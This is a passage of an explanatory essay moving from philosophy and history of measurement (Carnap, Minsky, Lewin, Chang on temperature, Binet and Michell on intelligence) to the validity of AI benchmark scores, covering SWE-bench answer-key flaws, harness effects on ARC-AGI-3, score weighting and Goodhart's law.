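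Older writers often called whole peoples primitive because they had few number words. Vygotsky, in *Numerical Operations of Primitive Man*, uses that language but rejects the inference that people without words for numbers above two or three cannot deal with larger quantities. He thought they often reached the same results by their own methods, which relied more on memory. Scott (2021), in *Capitalism and the Triumph of Quantity over Quality*, objects to the language, and calls the mathematician Tobias Dantzig racist for writing about "savages" who had not reached finger counting. Scott contrasts this with a report that the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, saw no need to count and thought that counting people exposed them to harm. A society may do without a technique because it has no use for it. *Commodities and cognition* discusses Alfred Sohn-Rethel's proposal that abstract quantity grew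 out of the exchange of goods, which would mean that it appeared fairly late in human history.

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot probably gave the best description when he argued in *Intermediate Forms of Abstraction* that abstraction exists "in embryo" in perception but belongs to the fully developed mind. Rough grouping and a rough sense of amount come early, but most of the classification and quantification in an evaluation relies on strict definitions and exact numbers, which come later.

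### What depends on what

Rand's case for treating both operations as basic starts with the unit, which she defines as a thing regarded as a separate member of a group of similar things. To see two stones as two units, a person has to notice what they have in common and ignore their differences. According to passages published by the Ayn Rand Institute, this makes the formation of concepts "in large part, a mathematical process". In her account, the concept of a table includes having some height but doesn't specify the height. Her claim that no other species can regard things as units is doubtful, because researchers have trained a chimpanzee and a grey parrot to use numbers for small sets of objects, although neither came close to what human adults can do with numbers.

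Even if Rand is right about units, quantification depends on classification in a way that doesn't hold in reverse. Talbott points out that a person who took away every quality of a tree would have nothing left to count. Anyone counting the trees in a wood must first decide whether saplings and stumps are trees. Similarly, a researcher who counts the tests a patch passes has already decided what counts as one test. If the suite checks one function in fifty nearly identical ways, the count will mostly reflect that function.

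The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out this dependence more formally. He distinguished *classificatory* concepts such as "warm", *comparative* concepts such as "warmer than", and *quantitative* concepts such as temperature in degrees. Quantitative concepts carry the most information, because we can work out which of two bodies is warmer from their temperatures but can't work out their temperatures from knowing which is warmer. Carnap thought children usually learn the words in this order too, first "warm", then "warmer", then "temperature".

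To define a comparative concept of warmth, scientists need one rule for when two bodies are equally warm and another for when one is warmer. For a temperature scale, they need three more rules. The first assigns a number, usually zero, to an easily reproduced state such as melting ice. The second assigns a different number to another state, such as boiling water. The third specifies when two differences in temperature are equal, so that the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 70 to 80. Without the third rule, scientists could still mark numbers on a tube, but they would not know what the distances between them mean.

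Carnap's order supports a limited version of the claim that classification is basic, because measurement rests on classification, but it doesn't support the same claim about quantification, which comes last. A mind could also use quantities constantly in its workings without using them much in its reasoning, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought human minds were like this.

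### Minsky on the price of comparing

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky describes a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he calls agents. In section 28.3, *Quantity and Quality*, he explains why he writes so little about quantities in the book. He had no doubt that brain cells use them constantly, for example to summarise evidence or to set the strength of a connection. But he suspected that they matter less in higher mental operations, because comparing magnitudes "tends to terminate" thinking.

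Minsky starts from the observation that we can compare two different things only if we ignore their differences. Numbers make this especially easy because they keep no trace of where they came from. If you add five and eight and tell a friend only that the answer is thirteen, the friend can't work out which numbers you added. Minsky thought that the same happens inside the head. Once a mind has turned its reasons into amounts, the amounts can settle a decision, but only by keeping the mind from thinking much about the evidence behind them.

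Minsky still thought that minds sometimes have to weigh alternatives in a common currency, as when someone at a fork in the road cannot stay there and must go left or right. He thought that parts of the brain may use any scarce chemical or electrical quantity available for this, much as people have used coins or bags of salt. The mistake is to treat properties that a currency has by convention as if it had them by nature. Sugar, for instance, has no sweetness of its own. On Minsky's account, animals evolved to treat its taste as a sign of success because sugar supplies energy, is easy to detect, and usually means that other food is nearby. Sweetness is therefore a proxy for nourishment.

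Minsky was right that a total hides its parts, but this does not make measurement crude. Ordinary words hide differences too, and "a good patch" may be less informative than "a patch that passes 48 of 50 tests". Minsky's friend could also recover the parts of the thirteen if someone had kept the working. Similarly, a company that files its reviewers' comments with their scores can look up why an assistant scored badly.

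Counting can also start people thinking, because a count that contradicts a confident impression gives them something new to explain. Tow Center's *The Quantities of Everyday Language* discusses an author who supports a claim about a whole society with striking examples. Such examples cannot show what is typical, because both sides of the argument can find as many as they like. The text cites the historian G. Kitson Clark, who advised anyone wanting to generalise to try to count rather than guess.

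An exchange about wine raises the same issue for expert judgement. In the blog post *Quantities and Qualities*, the philosopher Mumford (2012) recalls being pleased to learn, at the port cellars of Porto, that a panel of experts decides by taste which wines are vintage, without any chemical threshold. He contrasts this with hotel stars, which depend on things like kettles and irons and often have little to do with how good the hotel is. A reader replied that even the vintage label has a numerical basis, because nobody would take it seriously if different panels kept reaching different verdicts. The tasters can judge a wine without numbers, but anyone who wants to know how far to trust them has to count how often they agree.

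### Lewin on explaining things by their class

The psychologist Kurt Lewin objected to using classification as an explanation. He first made this argument in a 1930 lecture in Berlin, published in German as *Der Übergang von der aristotelischen zur galileischen Denkweise in Biologie und Psychologie* and in English as *The Conflict Between Aristotelian and Galileian Modes of Thought in Contemporary Psychology* (1931). In Aristotle's physics, as Lewin describes it, a thing's class gives its essence, and its essence determines how it behaves. Light things usually rise and heavy things usually fall, so physicists concluded that these things had a natural tendency to rise or fall. They regarded whatever happened always or often as lawful, and a single unusual event as an accident.

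Physicists after Galileo replaced paired opposites such as hot and cold with continuous gradations. They also expected their laws to hold for every event, including rare ones. Lewin thought psychologists of his day were still closer to Aristotle. Because three-year-olds are often defiant, psychologists spoke of a defiant stage, and then explained a particular child's defiance by saying she was in it. Since the stage was only a name for how often three-year-olds are defiant, it didn't explain her defiance.

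Lewin criticized something narrower than classification itself. He compared Aristotelian concepts with the thinking of children and of "primitive" peoples because those concepts mixed description with value, as in the belief that circular motion is the highest kind, and depended on particular times and places. He also denied that mathematics was the core of the change in physics. According to Spinuzzi's (2017) blog post on Lewin's book *A Dynamic Theory of Personality*, Lewin regarded psychology's use of statistics as Aristotelian. An average over many children in many situations can show precisely how often something happens without explaining why it happened in a particular case.

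The same mistake is easy to make about software. Suppose an evaluator calls an AI system a weak reasoner because it fails a set of puzzles, then says it failed them because it is a weak reasoner. Reporting that it failed 62% of the puzzles makes the description more precise but doesn't explain the failures any better. To explain them, she would have to find out what the system does with a puzzle and which changes to the puzzle help it.

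### A good thermometer took more than two centuries

In an 1883 lecture to engineers, Lord Kelvin argued that people know something about a subject when they can measure it and express it in numbers. Without measurement, he thought, their knowledge was meagre and unsatisfactory, perhaps a beginning but hardly yet science. The Common Reader's *Why We Are Always Trying to Measure Up* credits him with the slogan that you cannot improve what you cannot measure, but the lecture is about knowledge rather than improvement. If Kelvin was right, quantification is far from a primitive form of thought.

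Temperature, which Kelvin himself worked on, is one of the best examples. People have always been able to tell hot from cold, but the ancient Greeks, who measured length, area, volume, angle, weight and time, could only speculate that temperature might be a quantity. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how it became measurable. By the early seventeenth century, natural philosophers had glass tubes in which air or liquid moved as the surroundings grew warmer. Anybody could paint numbered lines on the glass, but scientists didn't establish what the numbers meant until the nineteenth century.

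One difficulty was finding fixed points. Early proposals included the melting point of butter and the temperature of the cellars under the Paris Observatory. Even boiling water was unreliable, because its temperature depended on the vessel and on how vigorously it had to bubble to count as boiling. In the 1770s the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to work out how to fix the boiling point.

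Carnap's last rule, about equal differences, caused even more trouble. Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, another with alcohol and a third with water, mark each 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks evenly. All three agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and the water thermometer about 26. At most one of them can be right. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, we would already need a thermometer we could trust.

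In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type to see whether they agreed with each other, which didn't require assuming that any of them was correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This tested only reliability, but it eliminated some candidates. Kelvin then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance. He and James Joule still had to work out how far real gases departed from this definition.

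Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of warmth, but later they used thermometers to correct that sense. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, and nearly everyone now trusts the thermometer over either hand.

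### Binet's classification

The first attempts to measure intelligence had the opposite problem. *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"* (Minton, 1998) explains that Francis Galton, who began the study of individual differences in the late nineteenth century, believed that intelligence depended on the sharpness of the senses. Experimenters can measure sensory discrimination quite well, for example by finding the smallest difference in weight that a person can feel, but it isn't intelligence. The statistician George Udny Yule later warned that people who cannot measure what they want may measure something else instead, "perhaps forgetting the difference".

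Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who produced the first widely used intelligence scale, had the more practical aim of finding out whether a child was behind others of the same age, so that schools could place pupils in special classes without relying on parents or on a doctor's quick impression. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), they compared psychologists who invented tests without trying them on children to a man who explores Algeria on a map in his dressing gown. They had tried their own tests at the Salpêtrière hospital and in Paris primary schools, and discarded many.

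Binet and Simon criticized an earlier scheme by two doctors, Blin and Damaye, just as strongly. An examiner asked a child several questions on each topic and gave the whole set of answers one mark from 0 to 5, which another examiner might have marked differently. Every topic counted equally, even if its questions were harder or easier than the others, and children of seven or eight got full marks on questions meant for those over thirteen. Binet and Simon admitted that the fixed questions didn't vary with how the examiner felt that day, and that the scheme could pick out weaker pupils. But if one child scored 36 and another 70, the totals showed only that the second was nearer to normal, not what either child could do.

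Binet and Simon wrote that their scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence. We can measure a length by laying a ruler along it repeatedly, but we cannot lay one intellectual quality on top of another to see whether they match. They called the scale a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes was "equivalent to a measure".

In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell (2012) thinks this remark was far more important than later testers realised. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the phrase about a hierarchy and wrote "meaning?" beside it in his copy. Michell says that nobody pursued the objection. *The Meaning of a Binet Score*, a 1919 article, quotes the passage in full, so at least some testers had the chance to do so.

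Michell distinguishes three kinds of attribute. Nationality only sorts people into classes. Length is a quantity, because any two lengths differ only in amount, and a metre is the same whether we add it to ten metres or to a hundred. The third kind, which he calls a *heterogeneous order*, falls between these two. Its degrees have a definite order but differ from each other in kind. In an example he borrows from Immanuel Kant, the concepts human, primate, mammal and vertebrate form an order, since each includes the next. But what separates humans from other primates differs in kind from what separates primates from other mammals. Neither difference is larger or smaller than the other, so we cannot say how far apart the steps are.

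Michell thinks that mental abilities are like this. Suppose a mathematics test asks a pupil to add 7 and 5, then to find three quarters of 20, and then to solve an equation. A pupil who can do the second but not the first would be unusual, so the questions have an order. A pupil has to learn fractions to get from the first to the second, and some algebra to get from the second to the third. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 does not make these steps equal, and the letters A, B and C would carry the same information. Psychologists call this kind of ranking an ordinal scale.

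Abilities may still turn out to be measurable, as temperature did. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Jules Tannery argued against measuring sensations of heat, because they change in kind as they grow stronger and eventually become painful. He may have been right about the sensations, but temperature is a quantity. Test questions that differ in kind could likewise draw on a common quantity, and psychologists who believe in a general factor of intelligence think that one underlying ability contributes to success on all of them. Michell replies that they have no independent evidence that this ability is a quantity. A good fit between test results and a statistical model isn't enough, because abilities that were merely ordered could produce the same results. Physicists met the same challenge about temperature with two centuries of experiments and a theory, and testers have not yet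 done anything comparable.

Michell grants that Binet was largely right about practice, since most decisions based on test scores need only an order. Binet and Simon also hoped to say how many years ahead or behind a child was. This is a modest claim if it means only that a child of nine performs like an average child of seven. But the scale gives no reason to assume that a two-year lag at nine is the same difference in intelligence as a two-year lag at five.

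"Primitive" therefore describes assigning numbers much better than it describes measurement. Blin's examiners could give a child a mark out of five after a few questions, just as anyone could number the lines on a glass tube. To show that the numbers on the tube measured temperature, physicists had to find out which phenomena always occurred at the same temperature, which instruments agreed, and whether equal steps on the scale matched equal differences in temperature. If an AI system fixes 400 of the 500 software faults in a benchmark, counting the fixes requires no theory. But a researcher who treats that count as an amount of programming ability, so that going from 300 to 400 is as much progress as going from 400 to 500, needs the kind of evidence that Regnault and Kelvin had to produce for temperature.

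## What is lost when a capability is turned into a score?

Before an AI system can score 400 out of 500, somebody has to decide which ability to test, pick the tasks, write the answer key, choose the software the system will use, and turn the results into a number. Any of these decisions can make the score a less accurate measure of the ability, even before anyone tries to raise the score.

### Saying what the test is about

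Bean and colleagues began their review of benchmarks with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that didn't introduce a test of what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts divided these up, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. The search covered only conference papers, so it missed tests that AI companies release on their own. The experts also often disagreed, so the results are best read as rough proportions.

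Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that the field broadly accepts; the rest had a contested definition or none. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a later article for general readers by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, reported that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition. That fits the review's counts only if many of the contested definitions were also unclear.

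"Harmlessness" is a contested term. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a drug would be fatal. One test designer may count a refusal as harmless, while another may count it as a harm to the patient. Which of two chatbots ranks higher could depend on the designer's view, and a reader who sees only the harmlessness scores would not know that.

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) distinguishes a system's skill, *S*(*t*), which is its success at solving problems at a given time, from *S*′(*t*), the rate at which that success grows with experience. He thinks *S*′(*t*) is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Suppose one system scores 80 today and 80 after a month of practice, while another goes from 50 to 65. On Wang's definition the second is more intelligent, even though the first has more skill. People start with fairly similar abilities,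 so a person's present skill is a rough guide to how fast they learn. It is a much poorer guide for programs, which can start at any level. Wang's definition suits his own work, since he develops a system that is meant never to stop learning. But a one-off test can measure only skill, so a designer who hasn't thought about the difference will end up measuring that.

Only 53.4% of the papers in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

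### Choosing the tasks

A capability can be well defined and still be tested with a poor set of tasks. The tasks may leave out part of the capability, a problem psychologists call construct underrepresentation. They may also make the score depend on something other than the capability, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, leaves out a lot of programming work. It contains 500 real software problems, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 from an earlier benchmark. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that all the problems come from twelve Python projects, and nearly half from just one, the web framework Django. About 87% are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features, and 4% involve reorganising existing code.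 The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could fix about 91% of the problems in under an hour each. These estimates may be too low. When METR, which tests AI systems, timed engineers on four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

The benchmark contains almost no system design and almost none of the work of figuring out what a customer with a vague complaint needs, though both are part of programming. They are missing largely because the problems had to be easy to grade. The designers kept only fixes that came with new tests, and these fixes tend to be small and self-contained. They then removed problems with unclear descriptions. Keeping the vague requests would make the benchmark more like a programmer's job, but very hard to grade automatically. Other designers face the same trade-off, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that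 Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

A model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, can depend on something other than the ability being tested. Epoch AI gives credit for a correct answer only if the model writes it as the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time but uses this format on only a third of the questions. If its use of the format is unrelated to whether it is right, it will score 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some models have scored below 25% for this reason.

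Whether formatting is irrelevant depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program needs the right format every time, and may want the test to check for it. But the score would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much physics the model had learned. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and letting models try again, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from physics errors.

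### Writing the answer key

To solve a SWE-bench problem, a model has to write a patch that passes two sets of tests it can't see. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. These tests come from the project's history. The programmer who originally fixed the fault usually wrote the new tests to check her own fix, so they may reject a different fix that works just as well.

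OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the model could not have known. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. The problem description doesn't mention this name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description left out. One of these problems, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a single fault, but the tests cover all three faults that the original programmer fixed at once.

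The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined, or 59.4%. That rate can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and these were more likely than the others to be broken. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set of 500, and the true share is higher if any of the remaining 362 are also flawed.

Even 16% is well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5 to 10% in June 2025. They examined 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%. They tried to be strict so that their estimate would be an upper bound, so they probably weren't just more lenient than OpenAI. OpenAI examined more than three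 times as many problems and had at least six engineers on each, so it may have noticed flaws that they missed. Some of the disagreement could also be a matter of opinion, since a requirement that seems unfair to an outsider may be obvious to someone who knows the project's conventions. Epoch AI's reference page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed" but still gives the 5 to 10% estimate.

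By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. We might have expected scores to level off at about 84%, because OpenAI's engineers considered 82 of the problems flawed for rejecting good patches. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Many of the flaws may be less serious than the engineers thought, because a good model can often guess what the tests require. Models may also have seen the original fixes in training, and OpenAI found signs of this in every leading model it tested. Either way, success on these problems is weak evidence that a model is good at fixing software.

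OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three stages at which people worked on or checked the problems, including a check that the tests were relevant. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, working five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

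Some of these flaws can raise scores rather than lower them. In 9.4% of the problems, the engineers thought the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. Even passing sound tests may not be enough for the people who run a project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers turned down many patches that had passed. Excluding the problems whose tests check too little, about 23 to 25% of the public set is still broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so the rough agreement with a separate audit is reassuring.

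Broken problems distort comparisons between models because they don't lower every model's score equally. A model that happens to name its function get_annotation will pass, while one that writes a better function under another name will fail. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about research on benchmark errors, flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

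### The software around the model

A language model only produces text. To play a game or edit a file, it needs another program that gives it information, carries out the actions it chooses, and determines what information it still has at the next step. Researchers call this program a *harness* or a *scaffold*.

Harnesses can make a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on whether a system succeeds and how many actions it needs compared with human players. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

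The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model has to write down anything it wants to remember in visible notes. The higher score came from a harness called the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results make it possible to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

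| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with the highest effort. Someone who saw only the Standard results would probably think Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play well, although it oddly did worse with low effort than with none. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter results would think reasoning effort hardly mattered.

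In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

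OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that people use in its products. ARC Prize wants every company's model to face the same minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to use Astra should care about how it performs with its usual memory, while a researcher who compares models from several companies has a good reason to give them all the same harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

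Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which its own coverage had also used, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, so the progress was real, but the comparison exaggerated it.

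A model's score on a coding benchmark can depend on the software used to run the test. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how similar choices at every stage of running a benchmark make any two scores hard to compare.

### Equal points and unequal gains

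Even with good tasks, a correct answer key and the same harness for every system, it isn't obvious what a difference between two scores means. Ordinal scores, like the levels in Michell's mathematics example, give only an order. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also correspond to equal differences in the property being measured.

These scales differ in how we can change the numbers without losing anything the scale tells us. With an ordinal scale, we can replace every score *x* with *f*(*x*), as long as *f* always gives a higher number for a higher score. With an interval scale, we can only use *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose three systems score 50, 60 and 70, so the gaps between their scores are equal. If we square the scores, we get 2,500, 3,600 and 4,900, which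 are in the same order but have gaps of 1,100 and 1,300. So if the original scores are only ordinal, it means nothing to say that the two gaps in ability are equal.

As a measure of ability, the percentage of tasks solved is usually ordinal at best, because how many points an improvement adds depends on which tasks the designer included. On SWE-bench Verified, engineers estimated that 194 problems would take less than 15 minutes, 261 would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 would take longer. A system that solves every problem in the shortest group and nothing else scores 39%. Learning to solve the middle group as well adds 52 points, bringing the score to 91%. Learning to solve the longest problems then adds only 9 points, although this may well be the hardest step. On a chart of scores over time, progress would seem to slow just as the system learned to solve problems that take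 engineers more than an hour. If each group had the same number of problems, each step would add 33 points.

Equal gains in points may also differ greatly in practical value. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a system has to get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If its success rate on each step is *p*, it will finish the job with probability *p*²⁰. Raising *p* from 98% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 67% to 82%, while raising it from 50% to 51% leaves the chance at about one in a million.

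Scores near the top of a test may no longer show differences in ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, uses the term saturation for the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. If two systems solve nearly every problem, one may be far more capable than the other, but the test has no harder problems to reveal the difference.

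Epoch AI tries to avoid saturation with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to put models on one scale. For example, GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Because the tests differ in difficulty, both scores could fit its single index value of about 142. Combining benchmarks makes it possible to compare models over a much wider range than any one benchmark covers. But we still can't assume that going from 140 to 150 is the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 160. Michell's objection to intelligence testers applies here too, since an ability whose levels can only be ranked could also fit the statistical model.

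Wang points out more generally that if a property is measurable, we can compare any two things that have it, but being able to compare things doesn't mean we can measure them. The comparison may have no natural unit. It may also be *partial*, meaning that in some pairs neither ranks above the other. If one system is better at proving theorems and another at fixing software, there may be no answer to which is more capable overall.

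Wang proposes basing the number on comparisons instead. If a system is more intelligent than *p* percent of the systems people have compared it with, then *p* can serve as its "IQ". He recognises that this number is only temporary. A system that beats 90 out of 100 others would have an IQ of 90, but if developers released another 100 systems, all of them better, its IQ would fall to 45 even though the system had not changed.

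### Adding scores together

To turn a partial comparison into a complete ranking, someone has to add up scores for different things. Vals AI ranks Claude Opus 5 first on SWE-bench Verified with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4%. It also gives separate results for problems of different lengths:

| Estimated time for an engineer | Problems | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
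| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 98% | 97% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 90% | 100% |

Both systems solved all three of the problems that would take more than four hours, so we can leave these out. If we treat each row as a separate test, Opus wins 96.8 to 96.2 when we weight the three scores by the number of problems, but DeepSeek wins 97.3 to 95.0 when we weight them equally.

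Both weightings are defensible. Weighting by the number of problems makes every fault count equally, which suits a project whose faults are similar to the ones in the benchmark. Equal weighting makes each length of job count equally, which may suit a company that wants to hand over longer jobs as well as quick fixes. In general, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, Opus leads by

*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 10*w*₃

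percentage points. If the two shorter groups keep their relative weights, DeepSeek moves ahead as soon as the longest group gets more than about 14% of the total.

Long problems get only about 8% of the weight in the published ranking. That weight reflects how many of them were left after the designers removed everything they couldn't grade, whereas a company that scores coding assistants for correctness and readability at least has to choose its weights. The task selection therefore determines both what the benchmark tests and how much each part counts.

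This example shows how weights work, but it's poor evidence about which system is better, because the gap in the longest group comes from about four problems and the overall gap comes from three. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Scale Labs gives margins of error on its leaderboard. For a score near 50% on 731 problems, the margin is about ±3.6 points. This matches the usual formula for a 95% interval, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of problems. For a score of 97% on 500 problems, the formula gives 1.5 points, more than twice the gap between Opus and DeepSeek. This margin accounts for luck in which problems the designers included, but not for mistakes in the answer key.

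Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence on a ranking. Suppose an evaluator averages two tests, and the leading systems all score between 95 and 97 on one but between 20 and 80 on the other. The ranking will depend almost entirely on the test with the wider range. The evaluator could rescale both tests to have the same spread, but then a difference of one or two problems on the easier test might count as much as a large difference on the harder one.

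Some rankings don't depend on the weights. Claude Opus 5 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 by 98% to 93% on the shortest problems, 97% to 88% on those that take up to an hour, and 90% to 74% on those that take up to four hours. It also solved one more of the three longest problems. It therefore scores higher with any set of positive weights, so people who disagree about which problems matter most can still agree on which model did better.

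## Why does a good proxy get worse once it is used to select or train?

Poor tasks, faulty answer keys and arbitrary weights can make a score inaccurate even when nobody is trying to raise it. A proxy that tracks quality well also tends to become less accurate once people use it to select or train systems.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Economists had found fairly stable relationships between the amount of money in an economy and things like interest rates, and governments hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, for example, banks and their customers can switch to another kind that the official money supply figure leaves out. The better-known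 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had published versions of a similar idea since 1969. Goodhart's warning was only about the indicator, but Campbell's law also covers the process the indicator should monitor. The more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts that process. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence. When teachers aim at the test scores instead, the scores become less informative and the teaching suffers too.

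Neither law explains how the damage happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, and they matter more under greater *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly people use a proxy to select, reward or train what it measures.

### Selecting the best also selects the luckiest

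Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. That version usually scores highest partly because it is better and partly because the benchmark happens to contain questions that suit it.

Let *Q* be a version's quality, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let the proxy be *P* = *Q* + *e*, where the error *e* averages 0 and has variance *s*². Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. For a version that scores *p*, the probability of any particular quality *q* is then proportional to

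exp(−*q*²/2) × exp(−(*p* − *q*)²/2*s*²)

The first factor is small when the quality is extreme, and the second is small when the error is large. Their product is another normal curve, with its peak and its average at

E[*Q* | *P* = *p*] = *p*/(1 + *s*²)

If *s*² = 1, errors vary as much as quality does, so on average each contributes half of a high score. A version that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. With a more accurate proxy, where *s*² = 0.25, a version with the same score would have an expected quality of 2.4.

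Selection also makes the proxy less useful for comparing the quality of the remaining versions. With *s*² = 1, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.71 across all versions, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those versions have nearly the same score but still vary a lot in quality.

In this model, expected quality still always rises with the score. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the highest scorer would always be the best choice, though probably not as good as its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. A version that scores 3 on a test with *s*² = 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 on a test with *s*² = 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.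 The correction improves estimates of quality, but it can't recover the better versions that a noisy test missed, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect.

### Rare but enormous errors

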